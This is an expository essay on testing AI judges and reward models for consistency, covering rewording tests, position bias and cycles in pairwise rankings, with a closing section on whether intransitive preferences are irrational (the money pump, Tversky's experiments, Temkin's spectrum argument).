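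The figures also mix inconsistency with inaccuracy. If the expected score for an essay was 3, a judge that gave it 4 every time would fail every time, despite being consistent. To isolate the effect of layout, the tester would have to compare the judge's verdicts on each altered essay with the same judge's verdicts on the original, then subtract the disagreement between repeated runs on the original.

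### Rewording the question

Yagubyan also tried a second version of the instructions on ten of the questions, with 20 trials for each judge and version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Random variation probably doesn't explain this. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 20 trials matches the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, which would lead to roughly one change. But the two versions did not ask for quite the same thing. One told the judge to be impartial, and the other also gave it step-by-step instructions, so some of the difference may be due to the judge working through the comparison differently.

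A cleaner test is to ask the judge both a question and its opposite, such as whether an answer is good and whether it is bad, so that the correct verdicts must be opposites. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 judges on four tasks in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* and found that the wording clearly influenced the verdicts.

A judge's answer to a yes-or-no question can reflect several effects at once. Other researchers had reported that language models have an exaggerated tendency to answer "no" or "yes" to moral dilemmas depending on the wording. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that "no" is a verdict, but also a particular word and usually the last option in the prompt. A model might favour it for any of these reasons, and a tester can separate them by printing "no" first in half of the trials and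 by replacing "yes" and "no" with other words. Huang attributes the bias to order and wording and finds no shift in moral judgment. A failed consistency check on a moral question may therefore be no evidence about the judge's morality.

### Rewording the item

Paraphrasing is the most ambitious check because it can change almost every word. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of alteration to RewardBench, a benchmark in which reward models must pick the better of two responses. Some alterations were paraphrases by a language model, while others introduced typos, added rows of quotation marks or renamed variables in code.

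The main test was whether the ranking stayed the same, and changes in the scores mattered less. Putting quotation marks around an answer makes it a little uglier, so a judge could be right to lower its score. But if both answers are changed in the same way, the better one should still rank higher.

All ten leading reward models lost accuracy, and the most revealing failure was in mathematics. In RewardBench, every correct solution happened to have its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Some of the models had apparently learned to favor boxed answers. This irrelevant change worked as a test only because the tester guessed what the shortcut might be.

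Paraphrase did less damage, lowering the accuracy of a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way by 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the type of material. These figures understate how often the rankings changed. If, out of 100 pairs, paraphrase makes ten correct rankings wrong and five wrong rankings correct, accuracy falls by five points even though 15 rankings have changed. Random variation is a minor concern here because most of these reward models calculate a score directly, without sampling any words. Wu and colleagues found that they could train a reward model to be more robust to paraphrase.

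Computer code is convenient for testing this, because a tester can rewrite a program and confirm that it still does the same thing. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026) reports that superficial variations raised or lowered the scores given by every judge tested, across five programming languages. These score changes are errors if the judge is deciding whether the program works, but they may not be if it is rating readability, since clear variable names help the reader.

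### A paraphrased poem

For literature, the wording is a large part of what the judge is supposed to assess. In *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, a chapter of *The Well Wrought Urn* (1947), the critic Cleanth Brooks argues that a poem cannot be reduced to a statement extracted from it. He compares a poem's structure to that of a ballet or a piece of music, in which tensions build and resolve over time, and holds that a poem is an experience and not merely a statement about one.

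One of Brooks's examples, quoted in Shmoop's *Cleanth Brooks Quotes*, compares "So wore the night" with "Thus night passed". Both lines say that the night went by. Brooks calls this shared meaning their "lowest common denominator", which is not the full meaning of either. Unlike "passed", "wore" suggests a slow and tiring night, and the first line has a regular beat that the second lacks.

Suppose a judge scores the first line 8 and the second 5. The check assumes that if two texts have the same meaning (P in the previous section), they must be equally good (Q). But poems with the same meaning can differ in quality, so both scores could be correct, and the difference does not prove that the judge made an error.

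Altering both items, as Wu and colleagues do, does not solve the problem. A judge might prefer a poem full of sound effects to one that is little more than prose with line breaks. Paraphrasing both could ruin the first and barely harm the second, and a good judge would then reverse its ranking.

The same objection applies less strongly to other writing. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the school essays, and the model may well have tidied up a 12-year-old's sentences. If the judge was grading the quality of the writing, a higher score could be correct. A different verdict on whether the essay had a thesis would be much harder to justify.

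### A reworded moral choice

Rewording a moral choice can change people's answers even when the choice itself stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 was given the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

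Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical". They compare rewording a problem to looking at two mountains from a different place, which should not change our opinion about which is taller. Each participant read only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the groups were otherwise similar, at least about half of the participants would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

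If exactly one of the programmes was the right choice, about half the answers were wrong. The share was about 53% if the certain option was right and about 47% if the gamble was right. One can dispute this conclusion in several ways.

The two programmes may be equally good. Both save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either, and wouldn't be making a mistake by choosing one today and the other tomorrow. The minimum error rates in the previous section assumed exactly one correct verdict, so they don't hold when there is a tie. They also don't hold for two poems of equal merit or for Yagubyan's pairs of similarly good answers.

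The descriptions may also differ in content. "200 people will be saved" does not state what happens to the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. Similarly, a reader might take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. A tester can fix this by giving both numbers in both versions and changing only which comes first.

Different wordings can draw attention to different considerations, but this does not justify a change of verdict unless the two programmes are equally good. "Saved" brings to mind the people one could certainly rescue, and "die" brings to mind those one would be abandoning. Both considerations are morally relevant, unlike the order of two options, but both were present in both versions. If the facts are the same and the programmes are not equally good, a judge that switches has given one of the considerations too much or too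 little weight in at least one version.

This reply works only if the rewording leaves the moral facts unchanged. People disagree about what those facts are, so a tester who treats two wordings as equivalent can be taking a side in a moral dispute. For example, "the doctor let the patient die" and "the doctor killed the patient" may describe the same death. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will say the sentences describe different acts, while someone who cares only about outcomes may say only the wording differs.

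### Which changes remain safe to test

A tester can repeat the request for any question, as long as the judge can call a tie. The tester can also swap the order of two separate poems or plans, but not of two scenes from one play, because the second may depend on the first. Rewording the instructions works too if the standard of judgment stays the same. For instance, the tester can ask which poem is worse instead of which is better and check that the judge names the other poem.

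Whether a change in layout is relevant depends on the material. Adding blank lines to a suspect's criminal record changes nothing relevant, but adding them to a poem may create new stanzas. In moral cases, a tester can usually change the names of people and towns, or the order in which the prompt presents the facts, but should be wary of replacing verbs such as "kill" or "abandon".

Paraphrasing is a safe test when the verdict depends only on what a text says, such as whether a plan would work, and when people have confirmed that the paraphrase has the same content as the original. It is a poor test of whether a judge can assess style. A poetry judge that always gave "So wore the night" and "Thus night passed" the same score would pass, but we should trust it less for scoring them the same.

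## How often do a judge's rankings run in circles?

To test for cycles, the tester asks the judge to compare stories two at a time and checks whether its choices fit a single ranking. The stories are not reworded, so the test avoids the problems of paraphrase. People disagree about whether a good judge of fiction must avoid cycles, but anyone who wants a ranking has to deal with them.

### Counting cycles

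A set of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Eight stories, for example, make 28 pairs and 56 triples. There is no need to inspect every triple, because the number of comparisons that each item wins is enough to work out the number of cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the formula, in which *s*ᵢ is the number of comparisons that item *i* wins:

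number of cycles = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1)/2

The sum counts the triples without a cycle. Each of these has exactly one item that beats the other two, and an item with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples. If four stories win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the sum is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4, which accounts for all four triples, so there are no cycles. If they win 2, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 2, so the other two triples are cycles.

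If the judge has compared every pair, we don't need to count longer cycles separately, because any longer cycle implies a three-item cycle among the same items. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. If C beats A, then A, B and C form one. But when some comparisons are missing, four items can form a cycle even though no three of them do.

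Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many items. For example, 500 hospital patients make 124,750 pairs. Pokharel and colleagues compared a random 40% of pairs and looked only at triples for which they had all three verdicts. About 6% of triples qualify, but they are a random sample, so their cycle rate is a fair estimate of the overall rate.

A cycle rate means little unless one knows what a judge would get by flipping coins. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles (one in each direction), so a coin-flipping judge makes a cycle in one triple out of four. For a set of *K* items,

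number of possible patterns of verdicts = 2^(*K*(*K* − 1)/2)

and *K*! of these patterns are rankings. With five items, there are 120 rankings among 1,024 patterns, so a coin-flipping judge avoids cycles 11.7% of the time. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, give the number of patterns as 2^*K*, which must be a slip, because five items would then have 32 patterns and 120 rankings.

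| Items | Pairs | Triples | Average cycles from coin-flipping | Most cycles possible | Chance that coin-flipping gives no cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 11.7% |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 14 | 20 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 30 | 40 | 0.00001% |

Pokharel and colleagues summarise the count with a coefficient that Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940 to measure the reliability of judges. It equals 1 minus the fraction of the largest possible number of cycles that the judge produces. A judge with no cycles scores 1. A judge that chooses at random averages 0.3 with eight items and gets closer to 0 as the number of items grows, so a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing how many items were compared.

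### How noise produces cycles

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a judge gets each comparison wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. Its verdicts form a cycle in only two cases:

- It gets only the comparison of A and C wrong. The probability of this is *e*(1 − *e*)².
- It gets A and B wrong, and B and C wrong, but A and C right. The probability of this is *e*²(1 − *e*).

Adding the two gives

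share of triples with a cycle = *e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*)

A judge that gets 10% of comparisons wrong therefore makes cycles in 9% of triples, and one that gets half of them wrong makes cycles in 25%, the same as flipping coins. With an error rate of 10%, 27.1% of triples contain at least one wrong verdict, but only a third of those are cycles, so the check misses the other two thirds. For instance, if the judge's only mistake is to prefer B to A, its verdicts fit the ranking B, A, C.

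The formula gives the same result for error rates of 10% and 90%, and zero for a judge that always prefers the worse story. The derivation works for any order, correct or not, from which the judge's verdicts depart with probability *e*. The cycle rate is therefore evidence of how often a judge departs from its own order, not of whether that order is right.

Real judges probably make more mistakes when two stories are close in quality than when they are far apart. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, accounts for this by giving each item a score and making the odds depend on the gap between scores. If the odds are 9 to 1 that the judge prefers A to B, and 9 to 1 that it prefers B to C, they are 81 to 1 that it prefers A to C. This judge still gets each of the two closer pairs wrong 10% of the time, but its verdicts on the three items form a cycle only 2% of the time.

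A tester can therefore lower the cycle rate by adding items of very different quality. Pokharel and colleagues prove that if items are evenly spaced under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling their number cuts the rate to roughly a quarter of what it was. They then tested three small open models, which chose which of two homeless households should get housing first or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. The cycle rate stayed about the same as the number of people grew, so they conclude that the models' mistakes did not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. But they formed the smaller groups by sampling at random from the largest one. Random samples should have about the same cycle rate as the whole group whatever causes the cycles, so this result is weak evidence about the cause.

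### A judge that always picks the first item

If a judge ignores the stories and always picks the one it sees first, its cycle rate depends on how the tester orders each pair. If the tester always presents the stories in alphabetical order, the judge picks A over B, A over C and B over C. This ranking has no cycles, but it only reflects the alphabetical order. If the tester chooses the order at random for each pair, the judge's picks are random too, and 25% of triples form cycles. If the tester shows both orders and averages the results, every pair is a tie.

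For this reason, a low cycle rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the tester ordered the items and how often the judge's verdicts survive a swap. Liu and colleagues measured both transitivity and the effect of order in ten models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. They calculated three scores:

- **Transitivity:** the share of sampled sets of five items that contain no cycle.
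- **Order:** the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same item after a swap.
- **Negation:** the share of comparisons for which the judge gives the opposite answer to the opposite question.

The models compared the coherence of summaries, the relevance of documents to a search and the order of events. The table gives some of the results for summaries. The last row is what a coin-flipping judge would score.

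| Judge | Transitivity | Order | Negation | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 57.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 66.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 73.8% |
| Coin-flipping | 11.7% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Llama 2 7B scored very well on transitivity but agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. GPT-3.5 made more cycles but agreed with people more often.

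Mistral 7B picked a different summary in 40.1% of pairs when the order was swapped, but only 4.9% of its sets of five summaries contained a cycle. Each set has ten triples, and a set with a cycle has between one and five cyclic triples, so only about 0.5% to 2.5% of all triples were cyclic. If Liu and colleagues had ordered each pair at random, chance would have decided the pairs on which Mistral flips, and we would expect many more cycles. A fixed order would explain why there were so few despite the frequent flips. Another possible explanation is that Mistral flipped mainly on summaries of similar quality, where a changed verdict creates few cycles.

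### Near-ties and close rivals

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare 20 language models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. For each pair of answers, the judge gave a probability that one was better than the other. To reduce the effect of order, the researchers showed each pair twice in each order and averaged the results.

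Xu and colleagues use a hard measure of non-transitivity and a soft one. The hard measure treats a probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and anything else as a win or a loss. It is the share of instructions on which the results of comparing three models in pairs fit no ranking, even one with ties. This share was 4.0% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 20.9% to 22.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, depending on which three models the judge compared.

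Most of these violations are not cycles, so they don't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo went in circles far more often. Suppose a judge gives A a 52% chance of being better than B, B a 52% chance of being better than C, and A a 54% chance of being better than C. These probabilities are consistent under the Bradley–Terry model, but the hard measure turns them into two ties and a win, which counts as a violation. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced many near-ties because it tended to favour answers in a particular position, and this preference cancelled out when Xu and colleagues averaged the two orders. When they dropped the tie category, the violation rate fell to between 0.25% and 1.99% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and between 0.25% and 2.86% for GPT-4-Turbo, with neither judge consistently better.

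The soft measure uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict each probability from the other two, then measures how far the predictions are from the actual values. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C with a probability of 80% each, it should prefer A to C with a probability of about 94%. A probability of 60% would not create a cycle, but it would be a large soft violation. On this measure, where zero means perfect consistency, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26 and GPT-4-Turbo between 0.11 and 0.14. The weaker judge was therefore less consistent, though not because it made more outright cycles.

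GPT-4-Turbo's rankings formed cycles more often when the models it compared were similar in strength. Without a tie category, cycles appeared on 0.25% of instructions for three models of clearly different strength and on 2.86% for three similar ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell better answers from worse ones.

Cycles among the three similar models usually occurred alongside position bias. GPT-4-Turbo made 23 such cycles, and on 22 of those instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one verdict. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause because some cycles occur without it, but for these three models only one did.

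Small inconsistencies can still change a leaderboard. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists, and any two lists agreed on the ranks of 61% of the models on average. Yet the overall win rates contained no cycles. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level with each other, so they should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%. Differences of this size can make neighbouring models swap ranks. When Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results, the ranking had a 96.4% rank correlation with human votes, slightly higher than AlpacaEval's 95.0%.

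### Few cycles, spread over many documents

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), Gupta and Kumar counted cycles for each of 30 articles. Each article had eight summaries, each by a different system, and four judges compared them for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Cycles made up only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one.

The second range, which Gupta and Kumar take as a sign of inconsistency that the averages conceal, depends on the number of triples per article. Each article has 56, so even a very low rate of cycles leaves at least one in many articles. On coherence, Llama 3.1 70B made cycles in 0.8% of triples. If these had fallen at random, about 36% of articles would have had at least one, and the actual figure was 33.3%. With 16 summaries per article there would be 560 triples, and the share of articles with a cycle would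 be much higher even if the judge were no worse.

Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated. On coherence, 4.1% of its triples were cycles. If these had fallen at random, about 90% of articles would have had at least one, but only half did. Some clustering is expected, because one verdict that goes against the judge's order can create several cycles. But on its worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, more than the 14 that coin-flipping would produce on average.

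Two features of the experiment make the rates harder to interpret. The prompt did not allow ties, so the judge could rank three equally good summaries in a cycle without making a mistake. This may matter most for fluency, because almost all of the summaries were fluent. Gupta and Kumar also showed the judge each pair three times, an odd number, so they can't have shown both orders equally often, and position bias may have raised or lowered the rates.

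They then tried to repair each judge's ranking by looking for the order of the eight systems that contradicted the fewest of its verdicts, and compared this with a simple ranking by number of wins. On coherence, the repair brought Llama's ranking closer to the human one, took GPT-4o-mini's further from it and made no difference for the other two judges. Each change amounted to one pair of systems out of 28.

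Mistral Small made far fewer cycles than a coin-flipping judge, but its ranking put 15 of the 28 pairs in the same order as people did, when chance would give 14. Removing the contradictions from its verdicts could hardly have helped, because doing so leaves the order behind a judge's verdicts in place.

### Cycles and repeated runs

A judge with few cycles may still produce a different ranking each time. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that shuffles the items at random and then answers every comparison according to the shuffled list. It never makes a cycle, but its rankings are worthless. Another method might make the same cycles every time and always produce the same final ranking. Among the small models in their housing and hospital tests, Llama 3 8B made the fewest cycles on all four datasets, while Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most stable rankings on all four but made the most cycles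 on three.

Newer judges do not necessarily produce fewer cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests judges on long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates may not be comparable with the others, because the paper counts a triple as testable only if two of its verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If the rates leave out all other triples, a coin-flipping judge would have a violation rate of 50% instead of 25%.

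*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) covers the most recent models in this literature. It tested seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair among 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues repeated each comparison many times, using four versions of the instructions and presenting the two items in both orders.

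Chawla and colleagues tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. If it could, a judge that prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. They measured how far the models fell short of this on average and compared the result with simulations of noise alone. The models fell further short than noise could explain, even when the instructions and the order of the options stayed the same. For Qwen 3.6 35B, the excess was typically 8.6 percentage points on the moral choices and 1.7 on the jokes, but only 0.02 on the cities.

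A judge can fall short of the rule without its preferences forming a cycle. In the example above, a judge that prefers A to C 75% of the time breaks the rule but still ranks A first. But some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

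Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may draw on several rankings, each free of cycles. If it uses the ranking A, B, C in a third of runs, B, C, A in another third and C, A, B in the rest, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in two thirds of runs each. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century that voters in an election can produce the same result. Taking the majority verdict over many runs reduces random noise, but here it would create a cycle out of answers that were consistent within each run.

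A statistical model with several orders usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a model with one. But this explanation does not cover Gemma 4 31B on the moral choices, where one order was enough for the statistical model even though Gemma had broken the rule more often than noise around a single order would allow. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like a mixture of orders.

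On factual questions, a mixture of orders is just confusion. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its orders and 41st in the one it used most. A mixture is harder to dismiss as confusion on moral questions, because human answers to the same dilemmas also fitted a mixture. About 59% of the human comparisons followed an order that protected children and pregnant women, while 26% followed one that put doctors and executives ahead of them.

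## Must a good judge of taste or value be transitive?

The minimum error rates given earlier depend on the items having a true ranking. If they have one, a judge that prefers story A to B, B to C and C to A has made at least one mistake. Some philosophers doubt that a true ranking always exists for questions of value. If they are right, such a cycle might not be an error.

### The meaning of "better"

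"Better than" seems to work like "taller than". If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, Ann must be taller than Carl, because each has a height and "taller" means having more of it. If each story has some amount of goodness, "better than" must be transitive for the same reason. A judge that scores stories one at a time and always gives a story the same score can't produce a cycle, whatever the scores are.

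Some comparisons are not transitive. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so a judge who reports this cycle has made no mistake. The argument from meaning therefore works only if a story's goodness does not depend on what it is compared with.

A second argument concerns choice. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, say that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other. In a cycle, every option has another preferred to it. An editor who asks the judge for the best of the three stories can't get a satisfactory answer, because for each story the judge considers another one better.

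### The money pump

Davidson and colleagues also gave an early version of what philosophers now call the money pump. A university offers Mr S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full professor to associate, and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant professor to full professor, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to him than the difference in rank.

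In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), the professor starts with the full professorship. He pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant job, $20 to swap that for the associate job, and another $20 to swap back to the full professorship. He now has the job he started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

The obvious objection is that Mr S. would see this coming. If he knows that he would pay for the third swap, he will refuse the second and stay an assistant professor, which he prefers to his original job. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version, so he changes the order of the offers:

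1. The dean asks for $20 to let Mr S. keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
2. If he refuses, the dean offers a free swap to the associate job.
3. If he refuses that too, the dean offers a free swap to the assistant job.

Mr S. reasons backwards. He would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would make him an assistant professor. He prefers the associate job, so he would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore make him an associate professor, and he would rather be a full professor with $20 less. So he pays the $20, although he could have kept the job without paying by refusing all three offers.

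The argument needs several premises. Mr S. must be willing to pay at least a little for what he prefers. At each point he must consider only the options still open to him, which rules out sticking to an earlier plan to refuse everything. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. And preferences that would force someone to do this in even one possible situation must be irrational in every situation, however unlikely the dean's scheme may be.

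An AI judge that ranks stories owns nothing and pays for nothing, so the premises about paying don't apply to it. The last premise comes closest to applying, because it doesn't require anyone to meet the dean. But it concerns preferences, and a verdict that one story is better than another is not necessarily a preference. To apply to the judge, the argument needs a further premise, that people who trust the judge should prefer whatever it calls better. Those people would then be open to exploitation, which gives them a good reason not to act on all three verdicts but doesn't show which one is false.

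Cycles can cause trouble even without trading. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) list vulnerability to agenda manipulation among the problems with cycles. Suppose an editor runs a knockout contest with the three stories. If A meets B first, A wins that round and then loses to C. If B meets C first, A wins the contest, and if C meets A first, B wins it, so whoever draws up the schedule picks the winner. Similarly, a program that revises a story whenever the judge prefers the new version could go from A to C to B and back to A, using computing time at each step.

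The money pump argument also doesn't rule out every violation of transitivity. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that it applies only to cycles. A judge might hold that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that A and C are equally good. These verdicts violate transitivity without forming a cycle, so the dean's scheme does not work against this judge. In 2010, Gustafsson had proposed using lotteries over the options to extend the argument to such cases.

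### Describing the options more finely

Someone accused of having cyclic preferences among three options can reply that there are more than three. John Broome is known for this point, and Gustafsson discusses an example. A man would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would make him a coward. He can reply that his preferences cover four options and form no cycle, because staying at home instead of visiting Rome is a different option from staying at home instead of mountaineering, and only the second is cowardly.

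The problem with this reply is that it can explain away any cycle. Davidson and colleagues make a similar move for preferences that change over time, treating an option today and the same option tomorrow as two alternatives. If people may divide options however they like, no set of choices can violate transitivity.

Gustafsson's solution is to treat two options as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. It can be rational for the man to care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that the alternative was a mountain. So staying at home counts as two options, staying as a coward and staying without being one. If he still prefers home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home without cowardice, his preferences form a real cycle.

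This defence rarely works for stories, because "story A when B is the alternative" has the same plot and prose as "story A when C is the alternative". It is more plausible for moral choices, where rejecting a particular alternative can be cowardly or unfair. A tester can check by writing the supposed difference into the description of each option and asking the judge again. But someone has to decide which differences may matter, and that is a value judgment that doesn't follow from transitivity.

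### Stories judged on several criteria

A judge can produce cycles by following a rule that sounds fair. Suppose it ranks three stories on plot, prose and originality and, in each pair, prefers the one that does better on most of these criteria.

| Story | Plot | Prose | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A judge that prefers whichever story wins on most criteria can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This happens if A beats B on plot and prose, B beats C on plot and originality, and C beats A on prose and originality. The cycle is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of voters. It doesn't require randomness or changes of mind, and the judge would give the same three verdicts every time.

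Economists have long known that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from experimental evidence and theory that utility theory, which requires transitivity, cannot even approximately describe people's preferences in many economic situations.

The majority rule is weak because it ignores the size of each advantage. If A's plot is far better than B's and C's, while all the other differences are slight, A is plausibly the best story, but it still loses to C. Adding up points for each criterion would avoid the cycle, but the judge would have to decide how much good prose makes up for a weak plot. A defender of the majority rule may doubt that anyone can put a number on this, but the rule can't be a complete account of which story is better if it leaves an editor with no best story. If the judge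 has only the ranks, the natural verdict is that none of the three is better than the others.

### Human cycles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described another rule that produces cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so she picks the applicant with the higher IQ score if the gap is more than three points, and the more experienced applicant otherwise. Suppose applicant A has an IQ score of 120 and six years of experience, B has 123 and four years, and C has 126 and two years. She prefers A to B and B to C because of their experience, but C to A because their scores differ by six points.

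Tversky also proved a more general result about judges that compare items one criterion at a time and then add up the advantages. With three or more criteria, such a judge is certain to avoid cycles only if doubling a gap always doubles how much it counts. An AI judge that compares two stories criterion by criterion could therefore produce cycles by giving small differences too little weight.

To see whether people do this, Tversky offered Harvard students pairs of gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by 25 cents and a 1 in 24 chance. Tversky showed each chance as the coloured part of a disc, which made small differences hard to see. He screened 18 students and kept the eight whose first choices suggested a cycle, who then made each choice 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose the larger prize in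 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six students showed cycles, and Tversky considered the results statistically significant for five.

In a second experiment, 15 students, selected from 36, chose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Their choices were intransitive in 30.7% of triples, compared with the 19.9% that Tversky expected from random variation around transitive preferences. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive. When shown the cycles, one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but then called the rule that produces them a reasonable way to choose.

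Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues recount in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the statistical test Tversky used in the first experiment. After correcting it, they found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight students.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a different objection in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching that day. Because she teaches in three buildings, her choices can form a cycle when averaged across days, even though she follows a consistent ranking each day. Chawla and colleagues propose a similar mixture of rankings for language models. This kind of mixture fitted the choices of at least six of Tversky's eight students.

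Using newer methods, Ranyard and colleagues found strong evidence against both transitive explanations, a single noisy ranking and a mixture of rankings, for three of the eight students. So some people probably do have cyclic preferences, but the clearest evidence comes from three of the 18 students Tversky screened, and he designed their gambles to produce cycles. This also doesn't show that cycles are reasonable. The student who blamed a mistake evidently thought they were not, at least until he heard the rule behind them.

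### Many small steps

The most serious challenge to transitivity comes from the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels. According to Pummer, Temkin based his 1996 argument on an example from Rachels. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* sets out the three claims behind it:

- Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only slightly less intense but lasts much longer.
- A series of distinguishable experiences leads from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
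- Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

By the first claim, a year of extreme pain is better than ten years of slightly milder pain, which is better than a hundred years of pain that is slightly milder still. After enough steps, the pain is a mild discomfort that lasts for an immense time. If "better than" is transitive, the year of extreme pain must be better than this discomfort, but by the third claim it is worse. So either at least one of the three claims is false or "better than" is not transitive.

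Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good*, distinguishes two views of what makes outcomes good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on what it contains, which supports treating "better than" as transitive, like "taller than". On the Essentially Comparative View, its goodness also depends on what one compares it with. For instance, duration might matter a lot when comparing two similar pains but hardly at all when comparing agony with mild discomfort.

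One can keep transitivity by rejecting the first claim and accepting that, at some point in the series, a slightly milder pain is not worse despite lasting much longer. That point is hard to locate, but perhaps only because the boundary is vague, like the one between a heap of sand and a few grains. Thomas (2021) argues in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply differently to a related argument about populations. They think some steps in a series lead only to something "almost better", a relation that allows cycles even though "better" does not.

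A drawback of each reply is that it denies something that seems obvious about at least one step. But people's judgments about billions of years of discomfort are probably less reliable than their judgments about ordinary cases, so the argument seems a weak reason to give up transitivity altogether. The argument also has limited bearing on stories, which seldom form a long series in which a small loss in one quality brings a large gain in another. Hospital priorities can form such a series, because a planner may have to weigh a large benefit to one patient against small benefits to thousands.

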